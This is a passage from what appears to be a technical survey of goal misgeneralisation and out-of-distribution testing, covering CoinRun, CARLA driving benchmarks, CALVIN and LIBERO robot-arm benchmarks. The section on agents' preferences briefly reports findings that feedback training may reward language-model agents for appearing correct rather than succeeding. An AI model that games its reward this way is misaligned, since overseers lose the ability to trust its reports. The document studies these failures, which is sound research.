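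The difficulty remains if only a few levels distinguish the two goals. Suppose a generator moves the coin in 2 per cent of levels, and an agent always runs right and hits 59 per cent of the moved coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did. It would score only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 percentage points, below an agent that always gets the coin. Few people would investigate such a small drop. Scoring the levels with moved coins separately would show a loss of 41 percentage points.

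This also applies to demonstrations. Using 10,000 differently textured tables would not fix the red-block test if the block stayed red on all of them. The evaluator has to identify a feature that never varies and then vary it. Unlike drawing new levels, this requires guessing what the policy might be using.

### Was the agent wrong?

Nothing in the training levels favoured fetching the coin over reaching the end, so the agent may not have made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the reward in CoinRun and in the maze as underspecified, and say misgeneralisation is then unavoidable if the learning algorithm's built-in preferences don't match the designer's intention. Armstrong and colleagues also say that the training data don't determine the intended goal. MAGICAL's rule that a person should be able to infer the goal from the demonstrations was meant to avoid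 this dispute.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) replies that the goal was correctly specified because the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. This shows that the designers had not chosen the wrong reward function, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The agent learned only from the rewards it received, and none of them came from a level where the coin and the end were in different places. The training data therefore didn't distinguish collecting the coin from reaching the end, even though the reward function did.

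The agent's behavior seems consistent with its training evidence, even though it wasn't what the designers wanted. The moved-coin test is useful regardless of who is to blame, because anyone who plans to use the agent where coins may lie anywhere needs to know that it will run past them. This kind of failure can also occur when the training evidence isn't completely ambiguous. In the maze with a small region for the cheese, going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward, yet the agent still relied on location.

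Armstrong and colleagues' own remedy suggests that little extra information may be needed. Their company's proprietary method recorded the start of play in 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further practice on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. The paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong, since the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Both agents also practised on levels with moved coins, so their scores are not zero-shot, unlike the standard agent's.

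In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The correct choice depends on what the designer intended, so they call this misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

### Later work on agents' preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in 8×8 mazes, some in a single stage and some with a second object as the goal in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing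 A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required this.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line, so an evaluator can't assume that agents will generally follow shape or generally follow colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so two agents that had most recently trained on the same goal could choose differently.

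The evidence from language models is thinner. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, a language model, had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for any values it lacked. It asked a redundant question even when an expression had no unknown values. The paper interprets this as a sign that Gopher had learned to ask a minimum number of questions instead of asking when it needed to. As with the coin, an evaluator would have to include expressions with no unknowns to see the difference.

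*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a conjecture that the same thing explains why InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper calls this example speculative, and a reward that failed to penalise such answers could also explain it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, argues that training on feedback may reward agents for appearing correct instead of succeeding at the task. The reward itself would then be wrong, which it isn't in CoinRun, but held-out tasks graded the same way would again fail to reveal the problem. One proposed remedy is to check an agent's intermediate steps, but the review finds that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and doesn't show that such checks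 can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

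## CARLA and CALVIN: testing in a town or room the demonstrations never showed

The moved-coin test changed something that was the same in every training level. Driving demonstrations recorded in a single town also share the same street plan, buildings and road surfaces. Two imitation benchmarks, one for driving and one for robot arms, check whether a policy depends on such shared features by testing it in a place withheld from training.

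### Two towns and six kinds of weather

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a driving simulator of the same name with two towns. Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, is for training, and Town 2, with 1.4 km, is for testing. The training data include clear days, clear sunsets, daytime rain and wet roads after rain, while cloudy days and soft rain at sunset occur only in the test. Combining each town with each set of weather conditions gives four test conditions.

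Their imitation policy was a behavioural clone trained on about 14 hours of human driving in Town 1. It received the image from a forward-facing camera and a route planner's command to follow the lane or to go straight, left or right at the next junction. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes the method. The commands don't include the lane's position, so the policy has to find the road in the image. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its destination within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions don't end the episode. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

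| Task | Town 1, seen weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, seen weather | Town 2, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| One turn | 89 | 90 | 59 | 48 |
| Navigate, empty streets | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Navigate, with traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |

On the hardest task, changing the town lowered the score by 45 points in seen weather and 40 in new weather. Changing the weather lowered it by 1 point in Town 1 and raised it by 4 in Town 2. The percentages are consistent with 25 episodes per weather condition, or 50 in the new weather, so the 4-point gain could easily be chance. If the only test had been in Town 2 with new weather, the score would have dropped from 83 to 42, and readers could not have told which change was responsible.

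The effects of town and weather aren't always additive. On the straight road, neither change lowered the score by itself, but together they lowered it by 15 points.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. They expect training in more varied places to help. They also tested a system with hand-written driving rules, which used a neural network only to recognise the road and obstacles. Its success rate in traffic fell from 77 per cent in Town 1 to 24 per cent in Town 2. The network had also been trained on Town 1 images, so much of the difficulty was probably in recognising the road rather than deciding how to drive.

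Town 2 may simply be harder to drive in. Its navigation routes are about half as long, which should make them easier, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues report no policy trained there for comparison. Reda and colleagues included such a control in their walking experiments by training separate policies on the wider range of starts.

### NoCrash: more demonstrations, worse driving elsewhere

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) kept the two towns but made success harder to achieve. In its NoCrash benchmark, any collision above a fixed force ends the episode as a failure, and the streets are empty, moderately busy or crowded. An automated driver with access to the simulator's internal state supplied 100 hours of demonstrations, all in Town 1. The cloned policy, CILRS, has a deeper image network than the earlier policy and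 an extra output that predicts the car's speed. It was usually trained on 10 of the 100 hours. The table gives success rates for training on 10 hours and on all 100.

| Traffic | Hours of data | Town 1, seen weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, seen weather | Town 2, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10 | 97 | 99 | 66 | 91 |
| Empty | 100 | 96 | 99 | 72 | 55 |
| Regular | 10 | 83 | 77 | 50 | 57 |
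| Regular | 100 | 87 | 80 | 49 | 43 |
| Dense | 10 | 43 | 47 | 23 | 25 |
| Dense | 100 | 42 | 38 | 21 | 13 |

The paper's main text compares only the first and last of the four conditions, and reports that success in empty streets drops by just 7 points in a new town with new weather. The appendix shows that the 10-hour policy's success fell by about 31 points in the new town when the weather was familiar. Codevilla and colleagues remark that earlier work had also found the combined change easier than the change of town alone, but they don't explain why. One or two of the familiar kinds of weather may be especially hard in Town 2. Separate results for each kind would show whether this is so.

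Averaged over the three levels of traffic, the policies with 10 and 100 hours of data score within about 2 points of each other in the first three conditions. In the fourth, they score 57 and 37 per cent respectively. Testing in the demonstration setting, or changing only the town or only the weather, would have given no reason to prefer the better policy.

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to dataset bias. Most driving is uneventful, so extra hours add many more examples of common behaviour than of rare reactions. One result is what they call the inertia problem. A car that has stopped, at a red light for instance, is usually still stopped in the next frame, so a cloned policy can learn not to press the throttle at low speed, and then never move off after stopping. This failure became more common with more data. In the empty Town 2 with new weather, 42 per cent of the 100-hour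 policy's episodes ran out of time, against 4 per cent for the 10-hour policy. The speed prediction is meant to make the network judge speed from the scene instead of relying on the speedometer reading. It raised the 10-hour policy's success in that condition from 66 to 90 per cent, but did not eliminate the problem.

Stopping at red lights is a clearer example of a skill that did not transfer from Town 1 to Town 2. The policy trained on 100 hours of data ran 27 per cent of red lights in Town 1 and 78 per cent in Town 2 with new weather. An older policy, whose demonstrators never stopped for lights, ran 82 per cent in Town 2 with new weather.

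The comparison between 10 and 100 hours needs caution because results vary greatly with the random seed used in training. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times and found that success in dense traffic could change by as much as 42 percentage points, or 38 when the image network had first learned from ordinary photographs. (They call these figures variances, but the variance of a success rate can't exceed about 25 per cent, so they must be some other measure of spread.) Of two policies that differed only in their seeds, one hit other vehicles more often and the other stopped too much. The error margins in the main NoCrash results come from repeating the test, not the training, so they leave out this variation. Runs with four seeds for each amount of data support the broader finding that 10 hours was often best, especially in dense traffic and new conditions. Without the pretraining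 on photographs, however, 100 hours gave the highest success rates.

### How the towns came to overlap

Within two years, *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reported that a reinforcement-learning agent achieved nearly perfect results on NoCrash in both towns. By then CARLA had more towns, and several new benchmarks used them in different ways.

The first CARLA Leaderboard runs submitted policies on 100 secret routes, though most of the towns are public. Its organisers also published 76 routes for development. *TransFuser* (2022) presents a widely used imitation policy trained in all eight public towns. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), the online test also uses Towns 7 to 10, of which 8 and 9 don't seem to be among the public eight. The overall score averages all routes, so it mixes results from familiar and unfamiliar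 places.

A single Leaderboard evaluation took over 100 hours, and each team had 200 hours a month. *TransFuser* therefore introduced Longest6, which anyone can run on their own computers. It uses the six longest public routes in each of Towns 1 to 6. The policy had trained in all six towns, so none were left solely for testing. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, state that Longest6 doesn't measure generalisation to new towns. Longest6 allows models trained on any data, so researchers can compare released policies without retraining them. Requiring that test towns be withheld from training would exclude many of those policies. The benchmark is still used, for example in *MeanFuser* (2026).

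Other researchers continued to withhold towns from training, but chose different ones. *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022) used Town 5 for testing and the other towns for training. The LAV benchmark withheld Towns 2 and 5. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) ran its policy on both a Town 5 test and the LAV routes to compare it with earlier work.

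Jaeger and colleagues tested their policy, TransFuser++, on both Longest6 and LAV. The main measure on each is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction; hitting a vehicle, for example, multiplies it by 0.6. TransFuser++ scored 69 in the familiar towns of Longest6 and 70 on LAV after retraining without Towns 2 and 5. The two tests also differ in their routes, traffic and treatment of stop signs, so the similar scores do not establish that the generalisation gap is close to zero. The automated expert that supplied the demonstrations scored 81 on Longest6 and 94 on LAV, which suggests that LAV is easier. TransFuser++ reached 85 per cent of the expert's score in the familiar towns and 74 per cent in the new ones.

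The later policies also receive target points, which the 2017 policy did not. These are map coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with only commands such as "turn right". In the withheld towns, the first completed 84 per cent of its routes and the second 56 per cent. The later policies therefore drive better in new towns partly because they are given part of the map. When a car strays from its lane, a policy with target points steers towards the nearest one, and so returns to the lane without having to recognise it. This shortcut fails when the next point lies beyond a bend, because the car then cuts the corner.

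### Bench2Drive and the second Leaderboard

Bench2Drive has 220 test routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. *iPad* (2025) describes them as spread across all CARLA towns, and *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 12 towns, 23 kinds of weather and 44 types of situation in the official training data. Because the training and test towns overlap completely, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "training" benchmark. It covers far more situations than the original two towns and reports separate scores for skills such as merging and giving way. TransFuser++ avoided all infractions on 67 per cent of the routes, but on only 40 per cent of those that test giving way.

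They compare this kind of test with level 4 autonomy, in which a car drives itself within a limited area. A company that runs self-driving taxis in one city it has mapped needs to know how they drive there, so testing in familiar towns is reasonable. But a score from familiar towns would not support a claim that the car can drive in a city it has never visited.

The second Leaderboard restored the separation, with Town 12 for training, Town 13 for validation and Town 14 for the secret test. In Town 13, Zimmerlin and colleagues tested versions of one policy trained with and without demonstrations from that town, a comparison that was missing in 2017.

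| Training data | Stops after about 1.5 km | Route completed (%) | Driving score | Infraction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Town 13 withheld | No | 50.2 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5 | 5.10 | 0.18 |
| Town 13 withheld | Yes | 10.9 | 3.73 | 0.12 |

If both policies drive for as long as they can, the one that has never seen Town 13 gets a slightly higher driving score, even though it completes less of the route and commits infractions at a higher rate. (The infraction coefficient is the penalty factor per kilometre, so higher is better.) The driving score produces this odd result because penalties multiply. If each kilometre multiplies the penalty factor by I, a car that completes a fraction x of an L-kilometre route can expect a score of about

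100 · x · I^(Lx).

This is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). On a route of 10.3 km, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below about 0.907, and all the policies in the table are far below that. When both policies stop early, withholding the town lowers the score by 1.37 points, or about a quarter. Some of this loss may come from having less training data, since adding Town 13 increased the training set from 337,000 to 531,000 frames.

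Zimmerlin and colleagues recommend withholding Town 13 in future work and replacing the driving score with one that doesn't reward stopping. On the secret Town 14 routes, their best entry scored 5.6 and the leading entry scored 6.9. Scores for identical submissions could differ by more than 1 point, so this ranking is uncertain.

### CALVIN's fourth room

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) withheld a room instead of a town. It simulates a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks. The scene has four versions, A, B, C and D, which differ in surface textures and in the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch. The desk, robot and fixed camera stay in the same places.

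The demonstrations are about 24 hours of "play", six in each room, in which people controlled the arm using virtual reality and did whatever they liked. Only 1 per cent of the data has written instructions. The main test has 1,000 chains of five instructions, such as opening the drawer and then pushing a block into it. The robot gets the next instruction only if it has carried out the current one. The instructions use wordings that don't occur in training.

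All tests take place in room D, but the training data can come from D alone, from all four rooms, or from A, B and C. (LIBERO, another popular manipulation benchmark, normally tests policies in the scenes where the demonstrations took place.) Mees and colleagues ran one cloning method, MCIL, on all three splits. The next table gives success rates in per cent, first on single instructions and then on chains. The last column gives the average number of instructions completed in a row, which is the sum of the success rates for completing one to five.

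| Cameras | Training rooms | Single instructions | First in chain | First two in chain | Average completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | D | 53.9 | 48.9 | 12.9 | 0.65 |
| Fixed | A, B, C, D | 35.6 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Fixed | A, B, C | 38.6 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Fixed and gripper | D | 51.8 | 34.4 | 5.8 | 0.42 |
| Fixed and gripper | A, B, C, D | 49.7 | 37.3 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Fixed and gripper | A, B, C | 38.0 | 30.4 | 1.3 | 0.32 |

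Removing D from the four-room data shortened the average chain from 0.31 to 0.20 with one camera and from 0.40 to 0.32 with two, but the one-camera policy did slightly better on single instructions without D. With the fixed camera alone, adding the other three rooms to D hurt performance more than removing D from the four, but with both cameras it hurt less. Mees and colleagues used the same training settings for every split and suggest that simply pooling data from different rooms may be fragile. As with Labyrinth and MAGICAL's clustering tasks, the policy performed so poorly even in familiar surroundings that its low scores in a new room are weak evidence about generalisation.

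Recent methods now score well in CALVIN's unseen room. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) reports an average of 4.53 out of 5 in room D after training in A, B and C, the best result in its comparison of recent methods. Its method adds a learned link between perception and action to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a network pretrained on images and text. Two other methods, LIRA and VLA-Adapter-Pro, score 4.52 and 4.50. The 4.53 has a standard deviation of 0.03 over three seeds, so the differences are too small to rank the three methods reliably.

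LIRA carries out the first instruction in 98.8 per cent of chains and all five in 80.5 per cent. Among chains that reach the fifth instruction, it succeeds in about 94 per cent. Later instructions seem to be harder because the robot starts them from wherever its own earlier actions left the blocks and the arm, which is the problem of drift again. A shortfall of about half an instruction could therefore occur in a familiar room too. To measure how much of it is due to the new room, researchers need to train the same method with D included as well. *Chain of World* (2026), for example, uses both splits.

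### One town, one room

A thousand chains give a precise estimate of how well a policy works in room D. They say much less about how well it would work in another room. Suppose a policy's true success rate varies from room to room with standard deviation σ_room, and individual episodes vary with standard deviation σ_episode. If an evaluator tests m randomly chosen rooms with n episodes in each, the variance of the average is

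σ_room² / m + σ_episode² / (mn).

With one room, more episodes reduce only the second term. Suppose success rates averaged around 50 per cent and varied between rooms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A thousand episodes in one room would then estimate the general success rate with a standard error of about 10 points, and spreading them over four rooms would cut that to about 5. The standard deviation here is invented, and a benchmark with one test room can't supply the real figure. Feng and colleagues' 0.03 can't be used instead, because it measures how much retraining changes the score in D.

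Testing only in room D distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts absolute scores. If D is easy, it is easy for every method, so the better one will usually still score higher. The ranking becomes unreliable if a method happens to suit D better than other rooms, which is more likely because researchers have been developing methods against D since 2021. None of CALVIN's three splits reserves a room for model selection, whereas the second CARLA Leaderboard reserves Town 13 for this.

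Researchers could partly remedy the problem with CALVIN's existing data by training four times, leaving out a different room each time, and reporting all four scores. The scores would give a first indication of how much results vary between rooms, although the four training sets would overlap heavily and the same designers made every room. The camera, desk and robot would also stay where they are in all the demonstrations, so a policy that depends on the camera's exact position would pass in all four rooms.

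## LIBERO: high scores in the demonstrated scenes and what altered scenes show

CALVIN lets researchers withhold the test room from training, but in LIBERO the policy trains on demonstrations of every test task in its test scene. LIBERO is the simulated robot-arm benchmark that papers on general robot policies now report most often, and scores on it have risen close to 100 per cent. Two benchmarks from 2025, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, alter the scenes to find out what the high-scoring policies have learned.

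Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, the type that PAIR builds on. The pretrained network links the word "bowl" to pictures of bowls, and researchers train it further on robot demonstrations to output movements. In *LaMem-VLA*, Qu, Gao and colleagues (2026) define such a policy as a function that maps the current camera image and an instruction to the next few actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three turn it and one opens or closes it. Their model outputs 16 actions at a time. The training is a form of behavioural cloning, but the pretraining could supply assumptions that MAGICAL's small networks lacked, such as that an instruction to fetch a bowl refers to the bowl and not the spot where it stood.

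### Fifty demonstrations, then the same tasks again

The usual LIBERO test has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts a grocery item in a basket. Every task in the Goal suite starts from the same arrangement of objects, and the instruction determines whether, for example, the bowl goes on the stove or on the plate. Tasks in the Long suite combine several steps, such as putting two moka pots on the stove. (Qu and colleagues also use a fifth suite, with 90 tasks.)

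A policy trains on 50 demonstrations per task and then attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 test episodes across the four suites. The instructions, objects, surroundings and goals are the same as in the demonstrations. Only the starting positions differ, by shifts that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as almost invisible to the human eye.

LIBERO is a 2023 benchmark designed to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another. Testing on the demonstrated tasks makes sense for that purpose, because learning a tenth task may worsen a policy's performance on the first. Researchers who train a policy on a whole suite at once still test on the demonstrated tasks, although they aren't trying to measure forgetting.

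Current scores are so high that they hardly separate methods. Qu and colleagues report an average of 97.6 per cent over five suites. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75 per cent for the model ABot-M0. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 per cent for its own model, and the best result in its comparison is 98.6 per cent. At a success rate of 97 per cent, 2,000 episodes give a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a difference of less than a point between two methods could easily be due to chance.

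### What stays equal between training and test

Zhou and colleagues define a task as τ = (ℓ, O, E, p₀, G). Here ℓ is the instruction, O the set of objects with their attributes, E the surroundings, p₀ the distribution of starting states and G the rule that decides whether the final state counts as success. Marking the test version with a prime, they describe LIBERO's protocol as

ℓ′ = ℓ, O′ = O, E′ = E, G′ = G and d_TV(p₀, p₀′) ≤ ε,

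where ε is much smaller than 1. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

LIBERO's test is weak because p₀ is so narrow that each object stands in nearly the same place every time. The description above doesn't quite capture this, because total variation measures the overlap between distributions, not distance in centimetres. If the demonstrations and the test both drew starting states from one distribution that scattered the objects all over the table, d_TV would be 0, as in an ordinary held-out test in supervised learning, but a high score would still show that the policy could find the objects.

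LIBERO-PRO changes the parts of τ separately. Zhou and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models: the open-source OpenVLA, and pi0 and pi0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged here from their results for each of the 40 tasks.

| Change | Example | OpenVLA | pi0 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Object appearance | A blue cup replaces a red one | 96 | 90 | 96 |
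| Wording | "Grab the bottle" replaces "pick up the bottle" | 97 | 92 | 96 |
| Surroundings | The task moves to another LIBERO workspace | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Position | Objects start in other regions | 0 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Task | The robot has to fetch the bowl, not the bottle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Qu and colleagues list OpenVLA at 76 per cent on the unaltered tasks, so Zhou and colleagues may have tested an improved version.)

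The paper's abstract reports that performance collapses to 0.0 per cent. All three models came close to that when the task was changed, succeeding in at most about 1 per cent of episodes. When objects were moved, OpenVLA and pi0 failed almost completely, but pi0.5 still succeeded in 21 per cent of episodes. New wording and restyled objects lowered success rates by at most 2 percentage points. The result for new wording contradicts the introduction's claim that the models cannot correctly follow slightly rephrased instructions.

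The effect of changing the surroundings while leaving every object in place varies widely with the model and the scene. In other workspaces, OpenVLA scored 0 on all ten Object tasks but averaged 90 per cent on the other three suites, whereas pi0.5 scored highest on Object, at 73 per cent.

The 21 per cent success rate for pi0.5 with moved objects is an average of very different results. The model succeeded in at most 2 per cent of episodes on 28 of the 40 tasks and in at least 88 per cent on seven. It put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet in 98 per cent of episodes but never put the bowl on the plate. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference. The objects may have moved less in some tasks than in others, or some may have moved to places that the arm had visited in demonstrations of another task.

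They also moved objects by increasing amounts. The success rates of OpenVLA and pi0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while pi0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to 0.4. If the unit is the metre, as is usual in such simulators, 0.2 is 20 centimetres, more than the "slightly different position" they mention. A gripper that repeated a fixed movement would miss most objects after a shift of a few centimetres, so any success at 10 or 15 centimetres would mean the policies can adjust their movements to some extent.

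### Is the remaining robustness real?

Zhou and colleagues call the high scores with restyled objects and reworded instructions illusory. They attribute these scores to policies that repeat memorised movements regardless of the objects on the table or the instruction given.

In one of their examples, the arm is supposed to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, it still put the salad dressing in the basket. They also show that the arm moved in almost the same way after they moved or removed the target object, reaching for the place where it used to be. They present these cases as illustrations and don't report how often each behaviour occurred.

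The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot with no usable instruction has only the scene to go on and can reasonably guess that it should do the task it has always done there. The demonstrations also never showed it when to refuse. The task change is a better test because the instruction is meaningful and uses actions and objects from the training data. The models still fail in about 99 per cent of episodes or more. A policy that ignored its instructions would score as well as usual after rewording and almost never succeed at a new task, which is the pattern in the table.

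Ignoring instructions can't fully explain the results on the Goal suite, though. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so the picture alone doesn't determine whether the bowl should go on the stove or the plate. The three models still averaged between 92 and 98 per cent with the original wording and between 93 and 98 per cent with new wording. They evidently matched each paraphrase to one of the ten original instructions. The models can therefore generalise over language to a limited extent, but this ability fails when an instruction describes a task outside those ten.

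In the Object suite, each scene had only one instruction. A policy could therefore match the demonstrations either by following the instruction or by recognizing the scene and repeating the usual actions for it. CoinRun's training levels had a similar ambiguity, because the coin was always at the end.

The claim is better supported for restyled objects. A policy that reaches for a remembered place will succeed whatever the object there looks like, as the replay policy did with the blue block. The scores with moved objects suggest that the models do this in most tasks. The likely exceptions are the seven tasks where pi0.5 usually succeeded when the objects were moved. In those tasks, its success with restyled objects may well reflect an ability to recognise them.

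Zhou and colleagues also asked a model to put the bowl on the stove and then turn the stove on. It could do either task alone but consistently failed at the combination. They conclude that it doesn't understand the goal or how the steps relate. The failure may have a simpler cause, since no demonstration of turning on the stove began with the arm where the first step leaves it. The same kind of drift makes the later instructions in a CALVIN chain harder.

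### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The next table gives each model's drop, in percentage points, from its score on the unaltered tasks.

| What changes | How | Average drop | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, moved round the scene, or tilted | 62 | 19 | 91 |
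| Robot's starting state | Different joint angles | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Image noise | Blur, jitter and similar distortions | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object moved | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Language | Longer or less direct instructions | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | New textures for the room or work surface | 23 | 3 | 65 |

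Whether the changes are modest, as Fei and colleagues call them, depends on the kind. The camera can move up to 75 degrees round the scene, which would require a policy to produce the same movements from a very different picture. A new starting posture for the arm seems more ordinary, but it reduced pi0's score from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent, and all ten models lost at least 45 points.

Pi0 scored 70 per cent with altered layouts in LIBERO-Plus but 0.5 per cent with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. These results may not conflict, because the LIBERO-Plus layout category combines two changes. Adding irrelevant objects hardly affected pi0 and four other models, while moving the target object lowered scores significantly. Fei and colleagues conclude, much like Zhou and colleagues, that the models have learned where the target was. Averaging the two changes hides most of this effect, just as MAGICAL's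 averages hid large losses on single axes.

OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 60 per cent after changes to the main camera when it also had a camera on the robot's wrist, while a version without one scored 17 per cent. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, like the egocentric view in MAGICAL. Fei and colleagues also replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of episodes. With both images black, scores dropped almost to zero. These models therefore don't replay movements blindly, although a black input is so unlike the training images that it could disrupt any network's output.

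The paper's abstract states that models tend to ignore instructions completely. For one suite and one model, the evidence is good. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations had always fetched the alphabet soup, it usually went for the soup. But a policy that completely ignored its instructions would lose nothing from rewording, and the ten models lost 25 points on average. (With blank instructions, Fei and colleagues report a significant loss only on the Long suite. This is puzzling, because a Goal scene doesn't reveal the task unless small differences in the starting positions give it away.)

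### Two changes at once

Most of these tests alter one thing at a time, while a real kitchen may have new lighting and a moved camera on the same day. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with either change alone, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They define a compositionality gap as a covariance between the two changes among successful episodes. Written out, it simplifies to

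Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

The gap is zero if the changes act independently, meaning that each removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. For example, a policy that scores 97 per cent without changes, 60 per cent with a moved camera and 77 per cent with image noise would then score 60 × 77 / 97, or about 48 per cent, with both.

Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps, meaning the policy did worse than it would have if each change affected it independently. Multiplying the results of single-axis tests would therefore overestimate how well this policy works when several things change together.

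### Training on the altered scenes

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks, which a program generated. Fei and colleagues used the same kind of automation to produce more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus in per cent.

| What changes | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 |
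| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 |
| Robot's starting state | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Language | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 |
| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 |

Further training raised this model's low camera scores almost to the level of the unaltered tasks, so the low scores did not reflect an inherent limit of the model. The result is useful to anyone who wants a policy that tolerates a moved camera.

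But the retrained model's scores have a different meaning, because its training covered all seven kinds of change, even if it included none of the test scenes. Fei and colleagues describe the improvement as robustness to unseen variations. A camera score of 92.8 per cent, like a high score on new CoinRun levels, shows success on new instances of a kind of variation that the training covered. Training on six of the seven kinds and testing on the remaining one could show whether training on some changes helps with others.

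The small gain for the robot's starting state may come from how such data has to be made. If only the camera, light or background changes, the demonstrator's movements remain correct, so a program can replay an old recording and save new images. But if the arm starts in a different posture, the old movements no longer lead to the object, so the program needs new ones.

*ROCKET* (2026) describes LIBERO-Plus as a larger collection of tasks and demonstrations for both training and evaluation. Scores on LIBERO-Plus are therefore comparable only if the models were trained on the same data. ABot-M0 scored 80.0 per cent, almost the same as the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, but *RoboSeed* reports that ABot-M0 had no training beyond ordinary LIBERO. Its generalisation gap of 17 points therefore reflects changes it had not been trained on, whereas OpenVLA-OFT had been retrained on such changes.

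### Changes to what the robot sees and to what it has to do

Models have improved quickly on LIBERO-Plus. The best of the original models scored 69.6 per cent overall in 2025, compared with 87.8 per cent for *ΔWAM* and 85.7 per cent for pi0.5 in 2026. With altered starting states, *ΔWAM* reports 96.2 per cent, while no model in Fei and colleagues' comparison had exceeded 46.2 per cent. Its model was trained on what the paper calls the official demonstrations. These were probably LIBERO's own, since the paper treats the unaltered scenes as in-distribution. If so, a model can be trained on LIBERO's demonstrations without becoming so sensitive to the arm's starting posture.

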